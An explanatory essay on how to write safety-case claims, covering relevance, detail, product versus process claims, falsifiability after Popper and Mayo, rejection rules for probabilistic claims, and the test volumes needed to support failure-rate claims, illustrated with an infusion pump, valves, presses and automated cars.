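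The distinction also explains a remark by the UK Ministry of Defence, which calls "System X is acceptably Safe" "less powerful" than a version that adds "to operate within Operating Concept Y". Taken literally, the version without a limit has more content, since it covers every use of the system, including Y, but nobody has evidence about every use. Naming the operating concept gives the author a claim that evidence could support and lets a reviewer check whether the evidence covers that use.

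When evidence falls short of a claim or counts against it, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group wants authors to amend the claim or the argument instead of leaving the evidence out. But an author can always make a claim easier to support by narrowing it, so the author has to check whether the narrower claim is still enough for the decision. If the alarm misses a partial blockage, for example, the author can limit the claim to complete blockages. The amended claim may be true, but patients' tubes can still become partly blocked. If the amended claim isn't enough for the decision, the project needs a better alarm or another safeguard.

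### Relevance

A claim is relevant if knowing that it is true would help someone judge whether the system has the property at issue. Relevance depends on the system as well as the claim's wording. "The motor stops within one second of a power failure" helps show that a factory press is safe, because a stationary press is unlikely to crush anyone. In an insulin pump, the same behaviour is a hazard because the patient stops receiving insulin.

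The ISA Working Group gives a detailed method for judging relevance. An assessor compares the certificate with the project's user requirements, application, environment and equipment model.

For the application, the group uses the example of a valve. A shut-off valve normally stands open and, in an emergency, has to close within a set time and seal gas-tight. A vent valve normally stands closed and has to open within a set time. The claim "This valve closes within two seconds" could be true and thoroughly tested without showing that the valve is safe as a vent, where the danger is that it fails to open. The group rates a match as red, its worst grade, if the certificate addresses different critical failures from those that matter in the project.

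If the user's requirements go beyond the standard named in the certificate, other certificates or evidence have to cover the rest. The environment includes temperature, humidity, corrosive or inflammable atmospheres and access for maintenance. The equipment should be the same model and revision, or the issuer should have dealt with the differences. In the group's illustrative criteria, an assessor accepts a certificate for an earlier version when the risk is low, but requires one for the exact model when the risk is medium or high.

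The group wants assessors to set these criteria before they look at any certificate, so that they have less opportunity to make an exception for a convenient one. It also doesn't allow "not verified" as a verdict on whether a certificate addresses the user's requirements. The assessor has to be competent to judge whether the claim, if true, would meet them. Judging relevance first is good practice for any claim, because a reviewer can discard an irrelevant one before spending time on its evidence.

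A relevant claim can also rest on evidence that isn't relevant to it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous assurance cases, discusses random tests that support a claim about reliability. These tests need an oracle, a means of deciding whether each result is correct. If the evidence that the oracle works comes from a previous version of the system, a critic can question its relevance to the present version. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group expects an author to justify any differences between the basis of the evidence and the context of the claim. In the pump example, the author would have to explain why trials at room temperature support a claim about use outdoors in winter.

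### Level of detail

How much detail a claim needs depends on its place in the argument. A broad claim near the top keeps the argument focused on its real objective. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats a claim that a system is "acceptably safe" for a stated purpose as a placeholder for more specific sub-claims. Claims close to the evidence need more detail, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* requires authors to refine their claims until evidence can substantiate them.

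One test of a claim is whether engineers would know what to fix if a reviewer rejected it. If the rejected claim is "the alarm works", they don't know whether to make the alarm louder, make it faster or teach patients what it means. They would know where to start if the claim were "the alarm reaches at least 60 decibels at one metre while the pump is in its case". A claim can also be too detailed. Rejecting "resistor R14 is within 1% of its rated value" might make no difference to anyone's safety, and reviewers would struggle to find the few claims that matter in a safety case with thousands like it.

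McGeorge and Glomsrud met this problem when they tried to build a single assurance case for the safe navigation of an autonomous ferry. They found this impractical because the argument needed too many parts with too many dependencies between them. Several companies also shared responsibility for the ferry and didn't necessarily want to disclose all their details to one another.

They gave each component its own guarantees and stated the assumptions under which those guarantees hold. The ferry guarantees that it keeps a safe minimum distance from obstacles. The situational awareness system guarantees that it provides predicted positions and dimensions for those obstacles, and whoever deploys the ferry guarantees that it has a valid route and a safe separation setting. Each guarantee is specific enough for one party to answer for it. This approach is useful for other systems too, because a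 claim that nobody is responsible for is likely to stay unsupported.

Comparative claims may be less detailed than they look. *A Structured Approach* gives the example of an AI system that is "at least as safe as" the previous version on relevant misuse benchmarks and consistency metrics. To check this claim, a reviewer must know which benchmarks the author means and how large a difference would count. Even then, the claim doesn't establish that the previous version was safe, so it can support replacing one version with another but not continuing to use either.

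A reviewer may also be unable to test a specific claim. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three researchers checked 178 candidate statements from AI model documentation and classified 56 as safety claims. They then separated the claims testable by prompting the model from those that depended on inaccessible internal information, an isolated component or an evaluation that outsiders couldn't reproduce. A developer might be able to check some of the claims that outsiders can't. Authors should therefore consider what evidence their readers can obtain, as well as what evidence exists.

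### Claims about the product and claims about the process

A product claim is about the system and how it behaves, such as "the pump sounds an alarm within 30 minutes of a complete blockage". A process claim is about the work people did on the system, such as "the team followed the standard". If the alarm fails, the product claim is false, but the process claim may still be true.

"The hazard log is complete" doesn't fit neatly into either group because it has two possible meanings. It could mean that the log contains every credible hazard, which depends on the pump as well as the document and could be refuted by an accident with an unforeseen cause. It could also mean that the team filled in every field of the form, which no accident could refute. The author should say which meaning is intended, because managers often use the first when they only have evidence for the second.

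ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 has a similar example: "All hazards are considered appropriately managed by safety panel." Unlike the standard's other examples, it has no explanation of which part of a claim it illustrates. On the most natural reading, it is about the panel's opinion, so it stays true if the panel is wrong and becomes false if the panel changes its mind, even when the system hasn't changed. To make a claim about the hazards themselves, an author should write that each one meets a stated risk criterion and cite the panel's opinion as support.

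*5 Criteria for Credibility* describes process arguments as arguments "by delegation" that have "minimal credibility". The reader has to trust that whoever wrote the standard had good reasons for each rule and that those reasons apply to this system, because the argument doesn't give them. The slides accept such arguments from consumers of a product but not from its producers, which is sensible. A factory that buys one valve can't repeat the manufacturer's tests, and the ISA Working Group says the purpose of a certificate is to spare assessors that work. The manufacturer has the design and the test results, so it can argue about the valve itself.

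The UK Ministry of Defence takes a milder position. It ranks types of argument in a general order of merit:

1. Deterministic arguments, such as a formal proof or a measurement that others can repeat.
2. Probabilistic arguments, such as a statistical estimate of reliability with its confidence level.
3. Reviews, such as an independent review with figures on how effective the review process is.
4. Qualitative or indirect arguments, such as the process that people followed or the competence of the staff.

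The Ministry ranks evidence about process last but still accepts it. The strongest reason for accepting it is that an inspector can examine a safeguard but not a hazard that nobody has thought of. Much of the evidence that a hazard list is complete therefore has to come from how people searched for hazards: who took part, which methods they used and which accident records they read.

Process evidence is also valuable where testing is not enough. *5 Criteria for Credibility* describes how NASA engineers searched the software of a 2005 Toyota Camry for faults that could cause unintended acceleration. They found no evidence of problems, but they pointed out that no practical amount of testing and analysis can guarantee fault-free software. Certain characteristics of the code had also hindered the testing. Records of how programmers wrote and reviewed such code can't prove that it is free of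 faults, but they can give some reason to expect fewer of them.

People also need to know about the process before they can trust the results of tests on the product. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group expects competent and authorised people to compile or approve evidence, and expects the evidence to be under configuration control, which tracks versions. A report of 300 successful trials is weak evidence if nobody knows which software the pumps were running. Barrett and colleagues extend this to the argument itself, holding that confidence in a top-level claim depends partly on the processes its authors used to check their logic and counteract bias.

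Barrett and colleagues explain that an author can justify a probabilistic claim indirectly, by showing adherence to a standard that defines the corresponding probabilities. They give the examples of ISO 26262 for electronic systems in cars and DO-178C for aircraft software, which can define how much rigour a given level of risk needs. This justification depends on the standard having a good record with similar systems. In 2025 they found that no such standard existed for frontier AI, so developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough.

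The value of a process claim can be treated as a factual question. The test in *Assurance 2.0* is whether evidence can discriminate between a claim and its negation. Suppose that 90% of teams with reliable alarms had followed the standard, and so had 80% of teams with unreliable alarms. Learning that a team followed the standard would then multiply the odds that its alarm is reliable by only about 1.1 (90/80). If only 30% of the teams with unreliable alarms had followed it, the same information would triple the odds. These percentages are invented, and few industries collect such data, but the example shows that a defender of a process claim needs to argue that teams who follow the process produce better systems than teams who don't.

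Process claims belong in a safety case as reasons to trust the evidence and the inferences, while the main argument should consist of product claims. Process claims can go in Hawkins's separate confidence arguments. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group similarly organises arguments around risk, confidence and conformance to standards. A reviewer can check the balance by crossing out every claim about plans, reviews, standards and staff. If nothing remains about how the system behaves, the case shows only that people worked on it. The working group warns that letting a case become a mere deliverable leads to what the Nimrod review called a "box-ticking" safety culture.

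### How sector guidance treats claims

The British assessors, the Ministry of Defence and the car industry each look for different weaknesses in a claim. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) comes from a consortium of car manufacturers, suppliers, engineering consultancies and academics. Its top-level claim is that "all appropriate measures have been taken" to prevent a personal transport service from harming people.

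MISRA chose this wording because the claim covers drivers, passengers, vehicles, roads and supporting services, which have no common way of avoiding harm and no single organisation responsible for them all. A context entry explains "appropriate measures" as compliance with appropriate legislation, workplace rules, engineering standards and so on.

The wording has two drawbacks. The claim could still be true if a car ran over a pedestrian, provided that everyone had taken the measures. The explanation of "appropriate" also repeats the word, so a reviewer still can't tell which laws and standards count. MISRA partly makes up for this lower in the argument, where supporting the vehicle claim involves identifying every way the vehicle could cause harm and showing that each has suitable measures against it.

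The scope of the claim is better. MISRA limits it to the intended use, people and environments, but also includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Including misuse, like the 1% allowance in the pump claim, stops a manufacturer from blaming every injury on the user. For instance, the manufacturer of an automated car can easily foresee that someone will open a door at a bad moment.

The three approaches would treat the claim "this valve complies with IEC 61508" differently. An assessor using the ISA Working Group's method would ask who issued the claim, for which model and application, and which parts of the standard it covers. The assessor would rank a certificate from an accredited independent body highest and the supplier's own declaration lowest. A reviewer at the UK Ministry of Defence would want to know the operating concept, and would prefer repeatable measurements of the valve to records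 of how the supplier developed it. In an argument modelled on MISRA's, compliance would be part of what "appropriate measures" means, so the claim would directly support the top-level claim.

The ISA Working Group's questions are most useful for a component that someone else has made, because the buyer depends on the issuer's honesty and competence. An author drafting a new claim would do better to start with the Ministry's advice, which is to write positive statements of objectives to be achieved, not requirements or aspirations. The Ministry also warns that a badly applied diagram can make an argument look more rigorous than it is, and that reviewers find it harder to notice what an argument omits than to check what it contains.

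Assessors who see only the finished document have particular trouble spotting what it leaves out. *Guidance on Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case*, from the IET, a British engineering institution, therefore calls it desirable for assessors to be involved during design and development, when they may learn things that support or refute claims in the safety case. For example, an assessor who attended the hazard meetings would know if the team never discussed what happens when a patient swims with the pump.

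## Saying what would show the claim to be false

An author can check a draft claim by writing down an observation that would make it false. For the claim "the pump sounds an alarm within 30 minutes of a complete blockage", such an observation could be a completely blocked pump that stays silent for an hour. If the author can't think of one, they need to reword the claim or tell readers what else could count against it.

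### Why one counterexample is enough

The reasoning behind this check comes largely from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) sought to separate empirical science from metaphysics by counting a statement as empirical only if experience could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" is empirical because a dry day would refute it, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because it is true whatever the weather.

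His argument rests on an asymmetry between proving a universal statement and refuting it. However many black ravens people see, they can't conclude that all ravens are black, because the next one may be white. But a single white raven contradicts the statement. Logicians call this inference *modus tollens*: if t implies p, and p is false, then t is false. Suppose t is "every model P pump sounds its alarm within 30 minutes of a complete blockage". It implies p, that the model P pump on the test bench will sound its alarm within 30 minutes when engineers completely block its tube. If the alarm doesn't sound within that time, t is false. If it does, t has passed one test but could still fail the next.

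Popper called the observation statements that a theory rules out its "potential falsifiers". A theory is falsifiable if it has at least one, and the more it rules out, the more information it gives about the world.

In practice, refuting a claim is rarely this simple. The prediction about the pump on the bench also assumes that the battery is charged and the tube is actually blocked. If the pump is silent, the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false, and as Popper pointed out, you can't tell which from logic alone. An author can prepare for this by listing such assumptions in the test plan, so that testers measure the battery voltage and the flow before interpreting the result.

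An observation that seems to refute a claim may also be mistaken. Popper wouldn't reject a theory because of a few stray reports. He looked for an effect that others could reproduce, though he said that sometimes nobody has to actually reproduce it. If someone reports a family of white ravens in a New York zoo and the birds then die, people can still question witnesses and read the zoo's records. Similarly, accident investigators usually can't repeat an overdose, but they can examine the pump and read its log. A report that nobody can confirm doesn't refute the claim, but it gives engineers a reason to look for the fault in bench tests.

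### What would refute each kind of claim

Popper's asymmetry applies to universal claims. Safety arguments also contain several other kinds of claim, and no observation could refute some of them until the author adds something.

| Form | Example | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | "All hazards have been identified" | One credible hazard missing from the hazard log |
| Existential, about a stated place | "An independent shutdown system is fitted" to this press | An inspection that finds none, or one fault that disables both it and the normal controls |
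| Existential, without limits | "There is a safe way to operate this press" | None, because nobody can try every way |
| Probabilistic | "Model P pumps cause fewer than one case of serious harm per 10,000 pump-years" | None in strict logic; a rejection rule has to supply one |
| Comparative | "This automated car is safer than a human driver" | None until the author names a measure and a baseline; then a worse result, judged by a rejection rule |
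| Evaluative | "The risk is acceptable" | None until people agree on criteria; then a breach of any of them |

A single unlisted hazard refutes the universal claim that the log lists every hazard, even if it has hurt no one. For example, if a nurse mentions in a meeting that toddlers chew on tubes, and the log has no entry for this, the claim is false. Searching for hazards can't prove the claim true, because one could still be missing from the log.

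Claims that something exists reverse the asymmetry. One white raven proves that white ravens exist, but no observation could show that there are none anywhere, at any time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns, where failing to see one in a particular place doesn't establish that there are none elsewhere. The claim about the shutdown system can be refuted because it concerns one press, which an inspector can search.

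Popper describes how another existential claim became testable. The periodic table implied that an element with atomic number 72 existed, but every search for it failed until Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties from his theory. Chemists then knew what to look for, and found hafnium. An author can likewise make the claim that a shutdown system exists testable by describing the system: "relay K2 cuts power to the motor within one second when anyone presses the red button."

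The word "independent" makes part of the claim universal, because it implies that no single fault disables both the shutdown system and the normal controls. An inspector who finds the relay has confirmed that a shutdown system exists, but the claim is still false if that system and the normal controls depend on the same power supply.

Comparative claims are hard to refute when the author doesn't say exactly what is being compared. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine comparing a new automated car that drives in fair weather on empty city streets with an average human driver, whose car is 12 years old and whose record includes driving in snow, at twilight and sometimes drunk. The new car could appear safer even if its software drives worse than a sober person would in the same car. Road type alone can make a large difference,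 since Koopman and Widen report that fatality rates per mile in Pennsylvania are about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

In another of their examples, automated cars have a fatality rate 10% below that of the human-driven fleet, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Switching on the computer driver makes the new cars less safe. It is then true that "these cars are safer than the average car", but false that "the computer drives more safely than a person in the same car". An author who means the second claim should write it, because it would then count against the claim if the computer crashed more often than people driving the same model on the same roads.

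### Rejection rules for probabilistic claims

A coin that lands heads a thousand times in a row is almost certainly biased, but the result doesn't contradict the statement that the coin is fair, because a fair coin has a tiny chance of doing the same. Popper admitted that this was a serious problem for him, since physicists do test statements about probability. He noted that without some extra rule, people could dismiss any regularity as an accident. They could even "explain" gravity as a very long run of luck among particles moving at random.

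His solution was for scientists to agree to treat extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis ruled them out, and to reject the hypothesis if they find a systematic deviation that they can reproduce. This agreement makes the hypothesis testable without changing it, though scientists could still reject a hypothesis that is true.

The pump claim needs a rule of this kind. With 20,000 pumps in use, its limit allows an average of two cases of serious harm a year. The manufacturer and the regulator could agree to reject the claim if investigators confirm six or more cases in one year. If cases occur independently, pumps exactly at the limit would reach six cases by chance in about 1.7% of years. Pumps with twice the permitted rate would reach six in only about 21% of years, and pumps with five times the permitted rate in about 93%.

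These figures also help to interpret a pass. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that would probably have found a flaw if there were one. She calls this the severity requirement. If investigators confirm five cases, the claim passes under the rule, but this is weak evidence that the pump is within its limit, because the claim would usually pass even if the pump had twice the permitted rate.

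The result matters as well as the rule. Rubin (2025) explains that severity in Mayo's sense belongs to a test, a particular result and a particular inference taken together. If there are no cases at all in the year, the evidence against a doubled rate is much better than if there are five, since a pump with twice the permitted rate would cause at least one case in about 98% of years. (How many pumps and years would settle the claim is a matter of sample size.)

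The choice of what probability of finding a flaw counts as high enough also matters. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that severity doesn't converge as data accumulate unless this threshold depends on the sample size. A fixed yearly rule for the pump has a related weakness. Over ten years, a pump exactly at the limit has about a 15% chance of breaking the six-case rule at least once. The parties should therefore agree in advance how to judge the accumulated record as well as each year.

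Severity also depends on where testers look. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, quotes Popper's advice to look for faults where they "might be expected in the light of all our knowledge". Suppose the pump detects a blockage by the rise in pressure behind it. At a low dose rate the pressure rises slowly, so engineers should expect late alarms. They would learn more about this weakness from ten passed tests at the lowest dose rate than from a hundred at the highest. Similarly, Hawkins designed his method for writing safety cases so that authors look for ways in which the system may not be safe, which helps to counteract confirmation bias.

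Mayo thinks that Popper's followers never justified this principle. Her own version relies on error probabilities, which are how often a test procedure would mislead people if they repeated it many times. It also distinguishes between a claim being well tested and being probable. Mayo (2019) uses this distinction in *Severe Testing* to explain why experts so often disagree about reforming statistics. For example, an engineer may reasonably think it very probable that a new pump's display works in bright sunlight because earlier models did, but the claim has passed no severe test until someone tries to read the display outdoors.

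Not everyone agrees that fixing the rule beforehand helps. An earlier version of Rubin's paper, *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024), argues that publishing a test plan in advance doesn't make severity in Popper's sense easier to judge, and doesn't make severity in Mayo's sense easier to judge if researchers may deviate from the plan. The point about deviations is a good reason to write a rejection rule without exceptions.

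A manufacturer making a safety claim should put in writing, in advance, how many cases in a year would show the claim to be false. It stands to lose money if the claim fails, and after a year with six cases it could sincerely argue that seven was always the sensible limit. A regulator who has the original number in writing doesn't have to guess whether the manufacturer would have argued for seven after a year with only two cases.

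### How claims escape refutation

A falsifiable claim can become unfalsifiable when people defend it. Popper lists four ways to rescue a threatened theory: add an auxiliary hypothesis, change a definition, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the competence of the theorist. Each is sometimes legitimate (experimenters do make mistakes, for example), so he proposed rules for using them. *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* reprints his "supreme rule", which is that no other rule of method may protect a statement from falsification.

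If a claim's terms are undefined, its author can choose their meaning after the event. When a patient sleeps through an alarm that was claimed to be effective, the author can say that "effective" only meant that the alarm sounds. Defining the term in a dated document before testing starts prevents this. Popper allowed scientists to change a definition when the change was useful, but required them to re-examine the theory as if it were new. Similarly, a new definition of "effective" should produce a new version of the claim, which reviewers assess again, including against the case of the patient who slept through the alarm.

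An author can narrow the conditions under which a claim applies in the same way. Popper quotes the chemist Joseph Black, who warned in lectures published in 1803 that "a nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena". Suppose a pump misses a blockage in a mountain village and the author adds "below 2,000 metres" to the claim. The new claim rules out less than the old one, and its only advantage is that it avoids the failure.

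Popper would accept an added hypothesis if it made the theory easier to test. The author could propose that low air pressure delays the alarm, which implies that the same pump's alarm will be late in a low-pressure chamber and on time at sea level. If both predictions hold, engineers have learned why the alarm failed and have a reason for the limit on altitude. The failure should still remain on record as a refutation of the original claim.

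A useful question for fixing conditions in advance, from McGeorge and Glomsrud, is whether a component's guarantee could fail while all its assumptions hold. A reviewer who can describe such a failure has found what would refute the claim. For the ferry's navigation system, that failure would be a near-collision when the route was valid, a safe distance was set, and the data about obstacles and the ferry itself were correct. The ferry should record its route, settings and sensor data so that investigators can tell whether the assumptions held at the time. Otherwise the supplier can blame any near-collision on a bad setting, and nobody can check.

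"All identified hazards have been mitigated" has a different loophole. If an unforeseen hazard kills a patient, the claim is still true, because nobody had identified that hazard. The claim also becomes easier to satisfy when the team searches less. Deleting "identified" makes it refutable but combines two questions, whether the list is complete and whether the safeguards work. A better solution is to keep the original claim and add a second: "On 1 March, the hazard log contained every credible hazard of home use." A failed safeguard would then refute the first claim, and a credible hazard missing from the log would refute the second. Because the second claim is dated, adding the missing hazard to the log afterwards can't make it true.

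A circular definition makes a claim true by convention. Popper discusses the view that a melting point of about 335°C is part of the definition of lead. If a sample resembled lead in every other way but melted at 400°C, people who held this view would say it wasn't lead, so no sample could refute the statement about lead's melting point. A safety case has the same flaw if its author claims that "the pump does not harm patients who use it correctly" and defines correct use as use that avoids harm. The author can fix this by defining the condition in terms of something people can observe without knowing the outcome. For example, correct use could mean following the steps in the user guide, and a complete blockage could mean zero flow through a separate meter, whatever the pump's own sensor shows.

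A claim that something will happen can't be refuted if it has no time limit, which is easy to overlook. A fault that has gone uncorrected for ten years doesn't refute "The manufacturer corrects every reported fault", because the correction may still come. Popper makes the same point about tossing a penny. No finite series of tosses can refute the statement that every head is followed at some time by a tail, but two heads in a row refute the statement that every head is followed immediately by a tail. Adding a deadline makes the claim about faults refutable: "The manufacturer corrects every reported fault within 60 days."

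People may also refuse to accept the observation. A manufacturer can usually find some reason to distrust a report from a frightened patient. The parties should therefore agree beforehand who will investigate, which records count and what happens if the records are missing. A sensible rule for missing records is that a case without usable logs counts against the claim, because the manufacturer designed the logging.

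### Claims that outsiders can check

Even when it is clear what observation would refute a claim, readers may have no way to make that observation. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) addresses this problem for companies that develop AI. It defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. A verifiable claim must therefore be precise enough to be false, and people must be able to get evidence about it. This sense of "verifiable" is looser than the one in "formal verification", a computer science term that means mathematical proof.

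A claim can be falsifiable even if outsiders can't check it. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer who claims, "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified." If the protocols are specific, one breach would refute the claim, but the evidence is inside the company, and an outsider might never learn of the breach. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend ways of producing evidence that others can use, such as third-party audits, records of how people developed a system, and rewards for anyone who reports a flaw.

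Other examples on their list would fail even with full access. "We will not create or sell AI systems that are intended to cause harm" is about intentions, so it stays true even if a system accidentally harms thousands of people. "Broadly, we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" is worse, because "broadly" allows for any single failure and people disagree about what society's interests are. Brundage and colleagues complain that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess from public information.

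Their definition is easy to meet, because evidence can make a claim more or less likely without coming close to settling it. A single successful blockage test makes it slightly more likely that the alarm is reliable. A regulator deciding whether to approve the pump needs the stricter kind of verifiability, where obtainable evidence would settle the claim to a stated confidence. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some important claims don't meet even their definition.

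### When the claim is a value judgement

A critic could object that this doesn't work for the claim at the top of most safety arguments. "The risk is acceptable" is a judgement about what people should put up with, and no measurement of a pump could show it to be false. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether value judgements can be true or false.

An author can avoid most of this dispute by claiming that the pump meets acceptance criteria C, provided that the parties agree on C before testing. If the pump then fails any criterion, the claim is refuted. The parties can still argue about whether C contains the right criteria, and Popper gives no reason to dismiss that question as meaningless. He proposed falsifiability as a way to distinguish empirical statements from non-empirical ones, and he insisted that non-empirical statements could be meaningful.

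The harder problem is that people may agree on criteria that leave out something they care about. Koopman and Widen imagine that automated cars halve road deaths, but that everyone the cars harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. If the only criterion were fewer deaths overall, the claim "the risk is acceptable" would be true, but most people would conclude that the criterion was wrong.

People also disagree about how much safer than human drivers automated cars should be. Koopman and Widen cite one report that popularised the idea of deploying them once they are 10% better than human drivers, and a survey-based study by Liu and colleagues in which a broadly acceptable goal was closer to a hundredfold improvement. Koopman and Widen propose that a car must meet several criteria at once. It should cause no more harm than human drivers in comparable conditions, avoid shifting risk onto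 vulnerable people, avoid driving negligently, conform to industry safety standards, meet regulatory requirements and address ethical concerns.

The car has to satisfy each criterion separately, so the case of the children at the school bus would refute the claim even in a year when deaths fell by half. Some of the criteria, especially the ethical one, still need to be made more specific, as "acceptable" was, before anyone can say what would breach them.

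### When nobody can decide whether the claim is true

*A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) holds that it is generally impossible to decide whether a claim in a safety case is true or false. Its example is the claim that a software component implements a requirement. Successful tests don't establish this, because they don't cover every case, the tools may wrongly report a pass, and people may misread the results.

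Researchers have responded by calculating how strongly the evidence justifies belief in a claim, and treating the claim as true if the result exceeds a threshold set in advance. But Nešić and colleagues describe a study in which Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve such methods and found unrealistic results for every one whose original example they could reproduce. In some methods, belief in the conclusion could stay fairly high even when a crucial premise was known to be false. Nešić and colleagues calculate only a lower limit for belief, so that cases where a premise is false do not add to it. They report that their method gave the expected results on the same safety cases.

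People can use a threshold to decide when to accept a claim, but the author must also say what would refute it. The objection is also much stronger against proving claims true than against proving them false. Nobody can test every blockage, but one confirmed case of a pump staying silent during a blockage refutes a claim about every blockage.

Refuting a broad claim usually requires refuting a narrower one. By *modus tollens*, this works when the broad claim implies the narrow one. In a safety argument, however, the sub-claims are reasons for the broad claim, which can be true even if one of those reasons is false. If an inspector finds no cage around the drive belts, the argument that the press is safe loses a premise, but the press might still be safe because the belts are too high to reach.

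Agreed criteria also help show what would refute a top-level claim. If the claim is that a press meets the criteria, and the criteria require that nobody can touch a moving belt, then a fitter who touches one has refuted the top-level claim as well as a sub-claim. Authors should therefore mark which sub-claims must be true for the top-level claim to be true, so that everyone knows which failures refute it and which only weaken its support.

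*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* reports a criticism of building up to a broad theory in this way. A theory that passes only when all its parts pass is less likely to pass the more parts it has. Suppose an argument has 20 necessary sub-claims, all true, and each test passes a true sub-claim 95% of the time. If the tests are independent, all 20 sub-claims will pass only about 36% of the time.

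This is a real drawback, but mainly for good systems. Adding tests of other parts doesn't make it easier for a faulty part to pass its own test. Investigating each failure and repeating the test under rules agreed beforehand is more sensible than allowing a system to fail one or two tests without explanation.

### When the refuting event is an accident

The observation that would most clearly refute a safety claim is often a death, but no one can wait for deaths to test the claim, and they may come too late to be useful. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles, when robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. Even over 270 million miles, that rate would mean only three or four deaths.

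Less serious events happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner. For cars, these are injuries and property damage; for the pump, they could be late alarms and doses that a patient corrected in time. Manufacturers can keep counting these precursors for as long as a product is in service. Engineers can also produce many of them deliberately in bench tests, with no patient attached to the pump.

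A precursor to harm, such as a late alarm, refutes a claim only if the claim rules it out. "Model P pumps seldom cause serious harm" is compatible with thousands of late alarms, because patients may notice the problem themselves. The author therefore has to state a limit on late alarms as a separate claim and explain why exceeding it would make serious harm likely.

That explanation can be wrong. Koopman and Widen doubt how accurately minor crashes predict deaths, and note that a defective software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet before anyone withdraws it. A long record of few minor crashes would not reveal this risk, so the author needs separate claims about how the company tests updates and how quickly it can reverse them.

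*Safety Cases*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, suggests that an author in this situation ask which properties the system needs, what evidence would show that it has them, and whether it is practical to obtain that evidence. If not, the author looks for the strongest related property that strong evidence could support, then decides what to do about the gap between that property and the one the system needs. For the pump, the related property might be that the alarm works on the bench at every dose rate. The manufacturer could deal with the gap by supplying the first 200 pumps only to patients whom a nurse calls every day.

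## Working out how much evidence would settle the claim

Once an author has said what evidence would refute a claim, someone has to decide how long to look for that evidence before relying on the claim. For a claim about a failure rate, a short calculation gives the time needed. It is worth doing this calculation before arranging any tests, because some claims would take hundreds of thousands of years to test.

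### Testing without a failure

Consider the claim that the pump's alarm misses fewer than 1% of complete blockages. Suppose the claim is false, but only just, because the alarm misses exactly 1%. It then has a 99% chance of passing one trial and a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing n independent trials. Testers want n to be so large that an alarm this bad would seldom pass them all. If "seldom" means at most 5% of the time, they need 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Writing p for the limit in the claim and taking logarithms gives

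n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 0.01 the right-hand side is 298.1, so the testers need 299 trials without a miss. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p. The same rule works for rates over time, with hours or years in place of trials.

| Claim | Evidence needed, with no failures, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
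| The alarm misses fewer than 1% of complete blockages | 299 trials |
| A memory board fails less than 10⁻³ times per year | About 3,000 board-years |
| Model P pumps cause fewer than one case of serious harm per 10,000 pump-years | About 30,000 pump-years |
| A flight control computer fails less than 10⁻⁹ times per hour | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

With 20,000 pumps in use, the manufacturer would collect 30,000 pump-years in 18 months. But the rewritten pump claim covers each of the first four years of service separately, so the manufacturer also needs 30,000 pump-years from pumps in their fourth year, and no pump will have been in use that long when the regulator has to decide.

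The 95% means that a system at or beyond the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test. The pump claim requires a probability of at least 95%, so passing the test is not enough to establish it.

Good systems can also fail the test. An alarm that misses 0.5% of blockages satisfies the claim, but it would pass all 299 trials only about 22% of the time. An alarm that misses 0.1% would pass them all about 74% of the time. A manufacturer who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs a product far better than the claim requires, or a longer test that allows some failures.

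### What one failure does to the total

If the testers allow one failure, they need the chance of zero or one failures to be at most 5% for a system at the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For small p the solution is about 4.7/p. The alarm now needs 473 trials instead of 299, and the memory board about 4,700 board-years instead of 3,000. Allowing two failures raises the total to about 6.3/p, and three to about 7.8/p.

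The testers have to choose the number of permitted misses in advance. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one miss and then extend the test to 473 trials. An alarm that misses exactly 1% would pass under this flexible plan about 7.6% of the time, so the testers could no longer report 95% confidence.

If engineers repair the alarm after the miss, the earlier trials tested an alarm that no longer exists, and a cautious reviewer would start counting again from zero. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City, University of London, discusses this problem in his 2021 talk *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*. He says that treating an upgraded vehicle as having no experience at all "seems crazy", but that how much the old record proves depends on how confident people are that the upgrade made the vehicle safer.

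### What the calculation assumes

The formula multiplies 0.99 by itself n times, which is correct only if the trials are independent. Suppose that 2% of pumps leave the factory with a dead sensor and never sound the alarm, while the rest always do, so the claim is false. If the engineers run all 299 trials on one pump, they have a 98% chance of picking a good one and seeing no misses. For this kind of fault, 299 trials on one pump give no more evidence than a single trial, so the engineers should have used 299 pumps.

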